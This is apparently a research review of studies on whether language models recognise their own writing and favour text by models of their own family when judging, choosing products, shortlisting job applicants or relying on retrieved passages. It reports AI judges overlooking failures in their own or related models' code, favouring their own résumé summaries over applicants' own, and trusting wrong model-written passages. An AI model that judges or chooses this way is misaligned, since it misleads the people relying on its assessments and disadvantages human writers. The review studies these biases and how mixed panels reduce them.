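*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of the test to find out why earlier studies disagreed. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, partly because a comparison shows how the texts differ. They also did better when the texts appeared in a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Models tended to identify well-written texts as their own. The gap in strength between the judging model and the model that wrote the text, measured by public votes on a leaderboard,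 explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each judging model's accuracy.

The researchers then estimated how well each model would do against a writer of equal strength. When pairs of texts appeared in a user's message, 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly. In the hardest version, which presented a single text as the model's own reply, all estimates were within 5 points of chance. A preference for good writing therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent recognition.

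Several other differences help to reconcile the sceptical studies with Desai and colleagues. The most important is probably the question each study put to the model. A model asked whether it wrote a text may refuse to claim anything it can't be certain of, as GPT-5 did, even if it can recognise the style. Asking which model wrote the text avoids this problem.

Results also depend on whether a model must name the exact model that wrote a text or only its developer. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model by the same developer. A model can't learn the name of a system released after its training data ends, and that data may not include its own name either. By the exact-model standard of Bai and colleagues, the newest models still fail on recent text,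 but the conjecture about families only requires them to recognize the developer.

The texts also differed in length. The core models' programs in the main part of the code study averaged 7 to 20 lines, while half the stories in the later study were longer than 2,000 words. Longer text gives more evidence of who wrote it, but the models in the study by Bai and colleagues did no better with 500 words than with 100.

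Newer models are better at related tasks. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had supplied its prose. The rate at which models got both right rose from 27% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 59% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for the best current models. But Sol, a new model that matched the best on that task, still failed to tell most developers apart.

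More reasoning might also help, but the evidence for this is indirect. Models in the code study had to give a one-word answer, while Desai and colleagues had models list and weigh evidence first. Desai and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning effort only for human authors. With maximum effort, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 38% of comments by Reddit users slightly familiar to it, up from 8% with low effort. But in a separate comparison of prompts for judging whether AI had written the prose, adding definitions and structured reasoning improved Sol's performance by only 0.2 points.

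Labelled examples may matter more. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read analyses of political statements by models from four families, with explicit mentions of identity removed. It named the right family 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With 40 labelled examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose to 99.6%. Meta's Llama 3.3 was near chance without examples and reached only 39% with them. A capable agent might therefore learn to recognise families while it works, if some of the stored notes it reads are labelled with the model that wrote them.

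### Styles that cross company lines

A model that names the wrong company may still be recognizing a real similarity in style. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Fable correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6, the two releases before K3, but for none by K3, so unfamiliarity with Moonshot's models does not fully explain the errors.

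Distillation would explain the change. Developers distil a model by training another model on its outputs, and the new model can pick up the original's style along with its skills. As Desai and colleagues note, Anthropic has reported that Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese companies distilled Claude. The readers attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk testified that xAI, which makes Grok, had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory accused Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling GPT-5.

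A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for many of the errors, is that a reader names a famous developer whenever it doesn't recognise a text. The readers cited few of Claude's distinctive traits for most of the texts by openly available models that they attributed to Claude, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three readers noted Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts far more often than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is good evidence that the styles converged but weaker evidence about why, since developers might also have trained on similar public text or aimed for similar qualities.

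A model family defined by style may be wider than one defined by developer. If a Claude agent favours Claude's writing style, it may also favour notes by Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 may favour Claude's notes. An experiment that groups models by developer would count this as a preference for another family, and would underestimate how much a shared style helps a text. Shared style could also make a population of agents less diverse than a list of their developers suggests.

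### Recognising a writer without being asked

Nearly all these tests explicitly prompt the model to consider who wrote a text. An agent choosing between two Stripe notes has no such prompt, so it may never consider who wrote them, even if it could name both writers.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models point out, without being asked, that text attributed to them isn't theirs. The experimenters replaced some of a model's earlier messages in a conversation with text from elsewhere, then asked the model to continue. Models almost never remarked on the change. When asked directly, some could tell the difference in some settings, though they sometimes relied on misleading clues. For instance, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record of programming work as their own if the work had succeeded. Their silence when not asked suggests that models rarely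 treat authorship as something to report, though they may notice a change without mentioning it.

A model may also respond differently to its own text without reporting that it recognizes it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured models' certainty about the next word as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 70B, it appeared even when the text was in the user's message, which is closer to how an agent receives a note.

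This response seems to be separate from the ability to answer questions about authorship. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer, it compared that text with an internal record of what it had planned to write, but only when it was about to report. The researchers could reverse its judgment by changing the record at that point. An agent reading another agent's note has no such record to compare it with. The experiments also used simple prompts and older models from five developers, so they don't show how a current agent responds to text by a model from its own family.

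Whether a model recognises a text as its own can depend more on the text's place in the conversation than on who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presented the same message as the model's own reply, a user's message or a system instruction. Models carried an internal mark for text in their own role, whether or not they had written it. When the researchers altered this mark, the models stopped recognising their messages and changed the role they took in a game that never asked about authorship, so the mark can affect behaviour even when a model isn't asked who wrote a text. But a note from a shared store usually reaches an agent as outside input, so the mark would not single out notes by the agent's own family.

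Training can make recognition influence a model's choices. Panickssery and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models to recognise their own summaries, and St. Amand and colleagues tested it by training models to identify another model's text as their own. After OpenAI's small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, was trained to claim a Qwen model's text, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher than before when judging other material. A Qwen model trained to claim GPT-OSS text ranked GPT-OSS answers a third of a place higher. Ordinary agents have not had this training, so these results don't establish whether recognition affects their choices.

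To test whether recognition affects agents' choices, researchers could have agents choose between unlabelled notes and only afterwards ask them who wrote each one. Even if the agents favoured notes they attributed to their own family, recognition might not be the cause. For example, a model might identify Claude's writing by its dry wit, but choose it because it prefers dry wit from any writer. Researchers could separate recognition from preference for a style by giving some notes false labels, or by changing the features that identify a writer while keeping those that the agents prefer.

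## Does the favour extend to other models of the same family?

An agent sees its own text mainly in its own drafts and notes. In a large population, most of the text from its family comes from other models, such as larger or smaller ones in the same series, or versions the developer has since replaced. For example, the Claude note about Stripe might come from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 and reach one running on Claude Opus 5.5. If models favoured only their own output, a style would have an advantage only among agents running on the same model, and might lose it at the next upgrade.

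Evidence that a model favours its own text doesn't establish whether it also favours text from other models in its family, since that text matches its knowledge and habits only in part, not exactly as its own does. Same-family preference should be measured separately, using judges that don't grade their own text.

Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. They used four families of openly available models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI). Each family answered the same 194 open-ended requests. One judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 194 requests × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0.5 if it won in only one, and 0 if it lost in both.

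### Separating kinship from quality

How much more a judge supports its own family than the others depends on the strength of the families' answers as well as on any bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support and the other three families' answers 46% on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. These figures make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's were the weakest, so even an unbiased judge would have favoured Qwen's answers over Yi's.

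To separate the two influences, Awuni and colleagues treat the support that judge j gives to writer w as a sum of four parts:

P(j, w) = μ + a(j) + b(w) + g(j, w)

Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is the judge's general leniency, b(w) is the general appeal of the writer's answers, and g(j, w) is the effect specific to that pairing of judge and writer. Every win for one answer is a loss for another, so each judge's support averages exactly 0.5 and a(j) is zero. The values of b sum to zero across the four writers. The values of g sum to zero across the writers for each judge, and across the judges for each writer.

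In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each writer, the obvious test compares cells along a row. For family f, the judge's support for its own family is μ + b(f) + g(f, f). Because of the zero sums, its support for the other three families averages μ − [b(f) + g(f, f)]/3. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

row difference = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

The appeal of the family's answers, b(f), is still there. The alternative is to compare cells down a column, which keeps the writer the same and changes the judge. The other three judges' support for family f averages μ + b(f) − g(f, f)/3, so:

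column difference = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The writer's appeal cancels out in the column difference, leaving the same-family premium. In the data, the row difference correlated strongly with the strength of each family's answers (0.95), while the column difference did not (−0.24).

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Column difference (premium) | Row difference |
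|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same amount of extra support, relative to what judges from other families would be expected to give. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was high, but the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers. The Yi judge gave its relatives slightly less than half of its support, far more than would be expected from any other family's judge.

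Across all four families, judges gave 0.551 of their support to relatives and an average of 0.483 to each unrelated family, a premium of 6.7 points (margin of error 5.3 to 8.4). The premium overstates how lopsided a single choice would be, because it compares a family's own judge with judges that include the rival's relatives, which favour the rival. The 0.551 figure is more useful for the Stripe example. Differences in quality cancel when averaged over the four families, so a reader choosing between equally good notes by a relative and an unrelated model would pick the relative's about 55 times in 100. That gives the relative's note about 1.2 times its rival's fitness.

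The premium held up in several checks. Two researchers compared a sample of the answers without knowing which models wrote them, and accounting for the verdicts they shared did not reduce the premium. However, they agreed on only two-thirds of the sample, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality. Smaller judges running at higher numerical precision produced a premium of 6.6 points, although the results for Qwen and Llama alone were no longer clear. Other reasonable analyses of the main data gave premiums from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

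The order of the answers often mattered more than who wrote them. The judge changed its choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The Gemma judge did so 78.8% of the time, which suggests that it picked the first answer in about 88% of cases. The experiment cancels out this effect by showing each pair in both orders, but an agent usually sees search results in only one. For an agent like Gemma, a note's position in the list could easily matter more than which model family wrote it.

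### Familiar phrasing

Familiar phrasing may explain part of this favour. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges favour text they find familiar. According to Ansari and colleagues' summary of that work, judges rated predictable text more highly than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that this held regardless of who wrote the text. A judge would then favour its own writing simply because it is the most predictable text the judge could read.

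The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (Models work with whole words and pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) For a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]/n)

If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2, which means the text is more familiar to the model.

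Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the words of unrelated models' answers a typical probability of about 25%, compared with about 50% for the words of relatives' answers. One would expect this difference if models in a family learn from similar data and pick up similar habits. It also fits the finding by G. and Lindsey that models are more certain of the next word when they read their own answers.

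Awuni and colleagues then tested how much of the premium is associated with familiarity. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and general style, judges related to the writer had about 35% higher odds of supporting an answer. Adding the answer's predictability to the regression reduced that figure to about 12%, a 61% drop on the log-odds scale. Predictability itself strongly predicted support.

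This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the premium. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change scale when a variable is added, so the reduction can't be read directly as a share of the effect. A more basic problem is that shared training could both make a relative's phrasing predictable and give the judge the same idea of what a good answer contains. A Claude agent might find a relative's Stripe note easy to predict because it recommends the fix the agent would have recommended, and choose the note for that fix. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality and advice the same.

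Some evidence also suggests that familiarity is not the whole cause. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check texts against lists of yes-or-no requirements, and sorted the texts into four groups by how predictable each judge found them. Even in the most predictable group, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own programs as in programs by unrelated models. For medical answers, the ratio was only 1.03. The groups were broad, so a judge's own text may still have been more predictable than the rest of its group. The test also covered judges' own texts, not texts by other models in the same family. Still, if predictability were all that mattered, the ratio for programs should have been much closer to 1.

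The same study found that judges overlooked failures much more often in programs they identified as their own (a ratio of 1.88) than in their own programs that they failed to recognise (0.72). Recognition may cause this leniency. But models also tend to claim text they rate as good, so a judge that has missed a program's fault may be more likely to identify the program as its own.

### Newer models and other tasks

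Awuni and colleagues tested models from 2024. The best evidence about current ones has to be inferred from two averages in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and they ranked the answers by both models in their family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues draw no conclusion about siblings from the second figure, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

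However, the two averages together imply a separate figure for siblings. Let S be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let B be the same for its sibling's answer. The family average is then (S + B)/2 = 1.27. The comparison with all seven other judges includes the sibling, which also favours the judge's answer, so it equals S − B/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives S ≈ 1.4 and B ≈ 1.2. Judges therefore favoured their sibling's answers by about 16 percentage points of win rate, more than four-fifths as much as they favoured their own.

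That is much larger than the premium in the older models, though it includes any disagreement between families about what a good medical answer contains. It's also an average, and GPT models may account for much of it, as they do for self-preference in the same study. In a small example from *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The study could not separate favouritism from an honest disagreement about quality.

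Other studies also find a premium, but not in every family. Żatuchin reports that Philipp and colleagues compared nine judges with physicians on clinical questions and found that siblings gained 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. According to Awuni and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) also found family bias after adjusting for answer quality, though its strength varied from model to model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judges compared feedback written by smaller models. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge favoured its smaller relative by 3.8 points and the Llama judge favoured its own by 2.6, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its relative. Qwen's premium of 7.6 points in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues may therefore depend on the task or the model version.

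Pombal and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They measured how often each judge marked a requirement as met when the text had failed it, then divided the rate for relatives' texts by the rate for unrelated models' texts. A ratio above 1 means that the judge was more lenient with relatives. The table shows the results for the largest judge in each family.

| Judge | Simple writing rules | Programs | Medical answers |
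|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's ratio of nearly 12 for programs is less dramatic than it looks, because its denominator is very small. GPT-5 judged 97% of all test results correctly, so it rarely overlooked a failure by an unrelated model. Its only relative in the study was also strong at programming, so the relative's remaining mistakes were presumably subtle. GPT-5 may also have been prone to the same errors, which could explain part of the leniency without any preference for a relative's style.

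The results for programs also qualify the earlier estimate that self-preference disappears when software can check the text. The requirements here were objective, but the judges had to predict whether each program would pass its tests. An agent that runs faulty code from a model in its own family will see the code fail, but an agent that only reads the code may approve it, and may do so more readily than an agent from another family would.

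For medical answers, the Claude and Llama judges were stricter with models from their own family than with others. The Gemma judges seemed to favour theirs, but much of this disappears when different judges' scores for the same model are compared. Relative to their usual standards, Gemma's 12- and 27-billion-parameter judges raised the smallest Gemma model's score by 3 to 4 points out of 100, but both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also raised it by 3 to 5 points. The clearest family effect came from the smallest Gemma judge, which raised the scores of the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while most other judges raised them little or lowered them.

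*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge whether models' answers to risky requests were acceptable. A plain comparison of failure rates showed no strong pattern of favouritism. But in a regression that adjusted for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, the odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge and writer were the same model. The regression appears to cover only five writers, which included the judges but no other models from their families. It is therefore good evidence that these models favour their own answers, but not that they favour those of related models.

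Judges seem to favour their own family little when they have a reference answer or a narrow question. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) had a GPT judge compare systems' answers about business projects with correct ones. Using a Claude judge instead didn't change the ranking of the five systems, and the GPT judge gave the other family's answers the larger advantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared three judges' scores for the same responses and found that they favoured models from their own company only slightly. Most of this effect came from the Google judge, while the effects for OpenAI's and Anthropic's judges were negligible or could be due to chance.

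For open-ended text, a reasonable working estimate for a typical family is a split of about 55 to 45 in favour of a relative. GPT-5.6 readers may favour relatives considerably more, and some Llama, Qwen and Claude readers may not favour them at all. For text with a clear right answer that the reader can check, it is better to assume an even split.

### Relatives by training

Judges may also favour models outside their own family if developers trained those models on the family's output. *Preference Leakage* describes how this can happen. A developer asks one model to write training examples, trains a second model on them, and then has the first model, or one of its relatives, judge the second. The judge scores the second model's answers too highly because they share its habits. According to Pombal and colleagues, the paper's main result is that judges can favour models trained on text the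 judges generated.

Developers worry about this mainly because it inflates test scores. Among agents, it could also extend Claude's advantage to notes by Kimi K3, if that model did learn some of its style from Claude.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found signs that models also favour others in their family. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 pictures and then scored all the captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how well each writer's captions were generally rated. Four of the models were built on Qwen, some of them by other organisations, and these four tended to favour one another. Of the 12 adjusted scores they gave each other, 9 were above average. About half would be above average by chance, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong.

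LLaVA-1.5 clearly favoured two of its successors. One reused part of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and the other was trained partly on captions that a LLaVA model had written. Both successors also belong to the LLaVA family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of inherited training from that of belonging to the family. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, but their developers haven't published enough about how they trained the models to explain why.

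### What mixed panels can correct

Researchers often use a panel of judges from different families so that no single family's bias decides the result. Suppose judges A and B each favour their own family by 5 points, and judges C and D belong to neither family. When the panel compares equally good texts from A's and B's families, the two biases cancel and the average is even. Without B, the other three judges favour A's family by an average of 5/3, or about 1.7 points. If A and B favour their own families by different amounts, part of the difference remains in the average even when both are on the panel.

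Changing the judges on a panel can change many close results. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each of the four families as their reference. A panel in which one judge was related to one of the two writers reached a different result for 18.5% of pairs. Not all of these differences reflect favouritism, because any change of judges will alter some close decisions. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the reference on 58.3% of pairs, largely because Gemma so often chose whichever answer came first.

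Mixed panels reduce the bias. Koyama and colleagues combined five image models and weighted their scores to match human ratings. The panel favoured each member's captions much less than that member had on its own, and agreed with people about as well as the best single judge. In Pombal and colleagues' test on programs, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own work as in unrelated models' work. A majority vote across five families reduced this to about 4 times.

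The votes and confirmations that agents leave on shared notes work like such a panel, except that its members are whichever agents happen to use the store. HubSpot's agents all run on OpenAI's models, so no votes from another family would offset any favour towards GPT text.

Even a balanced panel can't correct a preference that every family shares. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the rankings, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. If judges from all families overvalue length, adding more judges won't correct for it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges assessed whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

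Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that every model in their study had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". On both writing rules and programs, the judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict if their mistakes were independent, so several families tended to miss the same failures. A flawed note about Stripe could therefore win votes from Claude, GPT and Gemini agents, and those votes would look like independent confirmation.

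## When agents choose or reuse text, does the writer's family matter?

Besides scoring texts, which doesn't by itself spread them, agents make choices with consequences, such as which product to buy, which applicant to shortlist or which passage to rely on. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on such choices, tested whether language models favour items that other language models have described.

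### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 online-shop products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models then wrote descriptions of the same items: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

The models wrote from different material for each type of item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and each model wrote from that list. For papers, each model read the full text without its abstract. For films, each model received only the title and year, so it had to recall the plot.

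The same five models then chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a human and one by a model. They recommended a product or film to buy, or a paper for a literature review, and saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants were given the same choices without knowing who wrote the descriptions, but only for pairs where the model's description was by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

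| Items | Writer | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human choices are a check on quality, though a rough one because only six people judged each kind of item. If GPT-4's product descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them too, but they usually chose the human-written ones. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so better quality may explain some of its success there.

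Laurito and colleagues were concerned about discrimination against people, and their result is good evidence that these models chose model-written text more often than people did. It doesn't show that a model favors text from its own family, because no chooser compared descriptions from two different models. A GPT-4 agent that picked GPT-4's text over a person's might have picked Llama's over the person's just as often.

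### Separating a model's own text from model text in general

Because the same five models wrote and chose the texts, the data can also show whether each model particularly favored its own. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the experiment's public records, which hold 21,828 valid choices, and arranged them in three tables, one for each kind of item. Each table has a row for each writer and a column for each chooser, and each cell gives the share of choices in which that chooser picked that writer's text over the human one.

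Żatuchin averages the five diagonal cells, where a model judged its own text, and subtracts the average of the other twenty. This cancels each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general leaning towards model text, as did the calculation behind Awuni and colleagues' 6.7-point premium for families.

| Items | Model's own text | Other models' text | Own-model premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
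| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points |
| All three combined | | | +1.9 points |

The combined premium has a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so it could easily be zero.

Żatuchin also ran a permutation test to estimate how often a premium this large would turn up if authorship made no difference. The test changes which chooser counts as "self" for each writer, for example by treating Llama's column as Qwen's and Qwen's as GPT-4's, and recalculates the premium. If authorship made no difference, the result should be similar. Five columns can be assigned to five writers in 120 ways, including the true one. Of these, 17 gave a combined premium at least as large as the true assignment did, or about one in seven. A real own-model preference should have made the true assignment stand out much more.

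In 4 of 15 cases, the chooser that showed the strongest preference for a writer's text was the writer's own model. Chance alone would give about 3.

There is even less sign that models prefer texts by other models in their family. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models that shared a developer, and they chose each other's texts 2.2 points less often overall than their general habits would predict. This result comes from two cells in each table, so it's very weak evidence against a family preference. It also can't separate the effect of a shared developer from that of the difference in strength between the two models.

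Differences in the writers' general appeal were much larger, with the most and least appealing writers in each table 18 to 26 points apart. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. The models had what Żatuchin calls a shared taste, so GPT-4's style would have spread among any of them, including those from rival developers.

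### How small an effect the experiment could have found

Żatuchin estimates that the combined data had a 97% chance of revealing a true premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of revealing one of 3.4 points. The data provide little evidence about smaller premiums.

These points come from contests against human text, so they can't be compared directly with a choice between two models' notes. A rough conversion assumes that each text's appeal multiplies its odds of being chosen. When a text wins about two-thirds of its contests, each extra percentage point multiplies its odds by about 1.05. A reader choosing between its own text and an equally appealing text by another model would then pick its own about 51 or 52 times in 100. The top of the interval, 4.6 points, corresponds to about 55 in 100. The data therefore suggest a smaller effect than the 55-to-45 split that Awuni and colleagues found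 for relatives, but they don't quite rule out one that large.

The own-model effect remains in doubt despite more than 20,000 choices. A conventional regression that compares individual choices finds a highly significant effect, nearly four standard errors from zero, but Żatuchin argues that this is misleading because the cells vary far more than the number of choices in them would predict. In three separate runs, for example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Repeating the same choice thousands of times measures such variations precisely, but averaging them out requires an experiment with more models.

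The formula for the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) makes this clear:

standard error = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n)/(k − 1)]

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of choices in each cell, p is the typical share of choices that go to the model's text, and σ is the variation between cells that remains however large n is. Żatuchin uses 0.7 for p and 3.7 points for σ. With five models and 200 choices per cell, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Raising the number of choices per cell to 3,000 reduces the error only to 1.9 points and requires 75,000 choices in total. Using ten models with 200 choices per cell reduces it to 1.6 points with 20,000 choices in total, and gives a 92% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points. Żatuchin therefore recommends using more models, ideally several from each developer to separate the effects of family and self.

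The recommended design would also record the position of each text in every trial, because a model that chooses by position can seem to disfavor its own writing. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions almost 20 points less often than the other models chose them. But for 72% of these descriptions, it picked the same position in both orders, which pulls the result towards 50%. The other models did this for 26% of them on average. Among items where the order didn't decide the choice, Llama chose its own text about 2 points more often than the other models chose it.

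Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that whether models share one taste matters to that business. Anyone can check the figures against the public records, and the calculation is simple. The age of the models is a greater limitation. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, models from 2026 strongly favoured their own and their siblings' answers, so current models may not show an equally small premium.

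### Job applicants

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring, where the choice has higher stakes. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. A model then read two summaries of the same applicant, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

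In the latest version, from June 2026, the larger models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustment for length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Small models showed much less preference. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama model had no preference.

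Some of this gap may reflect information that the adjustments missed. The models read the whole résumé before writing, but the judge saw only the summaries. In one example, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and an ability to solve network problems. The models' versions add a degree, two languages and experience in several jobs, which an employer might reasonably prefer. But when Xu and colleagues had models polish the existing summary without adding or removing anything, most judges still preferred their own version to the original.

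To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five applicants entered each pool twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary the judge wrote, and the judge picked four of the ten entries. On average across three judges, applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted with the judge's summary than with their own. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

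None of this shows a preference for family. The simulation had no summaries by another developer's model, so GPT-4o might have shortlisted applicants who used DeepSeek just as often. The relevant comparisons are between a judge's own summary and another model's. Xu and colleagues ran these with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different developers. They again report gaps between selection rates, which imply the following shares.

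| Choice | Judge | Share choosing the first writer | Same share after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek or GPT-4o | DeepSeek | 64.0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek or GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 69.5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek or Llama | DeepSeek | 84.5% | 58% |
| DeepSeek or Llama | Llama | 53.4% | 49% |
| GPT-4o or Llama | GPT-4o | 72.5% | 52% |
| GPT-4o or Llama | Llama | 49.2% | 52% |

In the first row, DeepSeek chose its own summaries more often than not, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own even more often. The two models agreed about which summaries were better, so this row isn't good evidence that DeepSeek favours itself. The pairs that include Llama look more like self-preference. However, Llama split its choices almost evenly whichever model it was paired with, perhaps because it detected little difference between the summaries. If one model chooses nearly at random, a model with consistent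 preferences will look biased towards itself whenever its own text is better.

Comparing the two judges of each pair cancels out the summaries' general appeal. Based on the adjusted shares, a model would on average choose its own summary over an equally appealing one about 51 times in 100. In the test where models only polished the text, the figure is about 52. Based on the unadjusted shares, it is about 58, mostly because of Llama's even splits. The adjustments may remove too much, since a model could favour its own text because of the text's tone and choice of words. Still, the adjusted figures are close to those from the product, paper and film data.

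Eighteen people compared samples of the summaries, and once the analysis took their verdicts into account, no judge showed a statistically clear preference for its own text over another model's. But the samples were too small to settle whether such a preference exists. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o, for example, was 13 points, with an interval from −22 to 47.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the judges' preference for AI summaries over human ones. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Adding two small Llama models as judges and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap to 30. But the small models had little or no preference between the summaries, so their votes probably diluted good judgments as well as biased ones.

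### Passages that a model relies on

Agents also reuse text when they answer a question from material they have found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can show which source the agent relied on, even without stating a preference.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, used this to compare passages from Wikipedia with passages that models had written from memory. The readers and writers were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The test had three steps:

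1. The reader answered a factual question twice, once with only the Wikipedia passage and once with only the model's passage.
2. The researchers kept the question if each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two was right.
3. The reader answered again with both passages, in random order. Its answer showed which passage it had relied on.

Readers relied heavily on the model's passage even when it was wrong. On questions that only the Wikipedia passage answered correctly, GPT-4 gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time when it also had a passage it had written.

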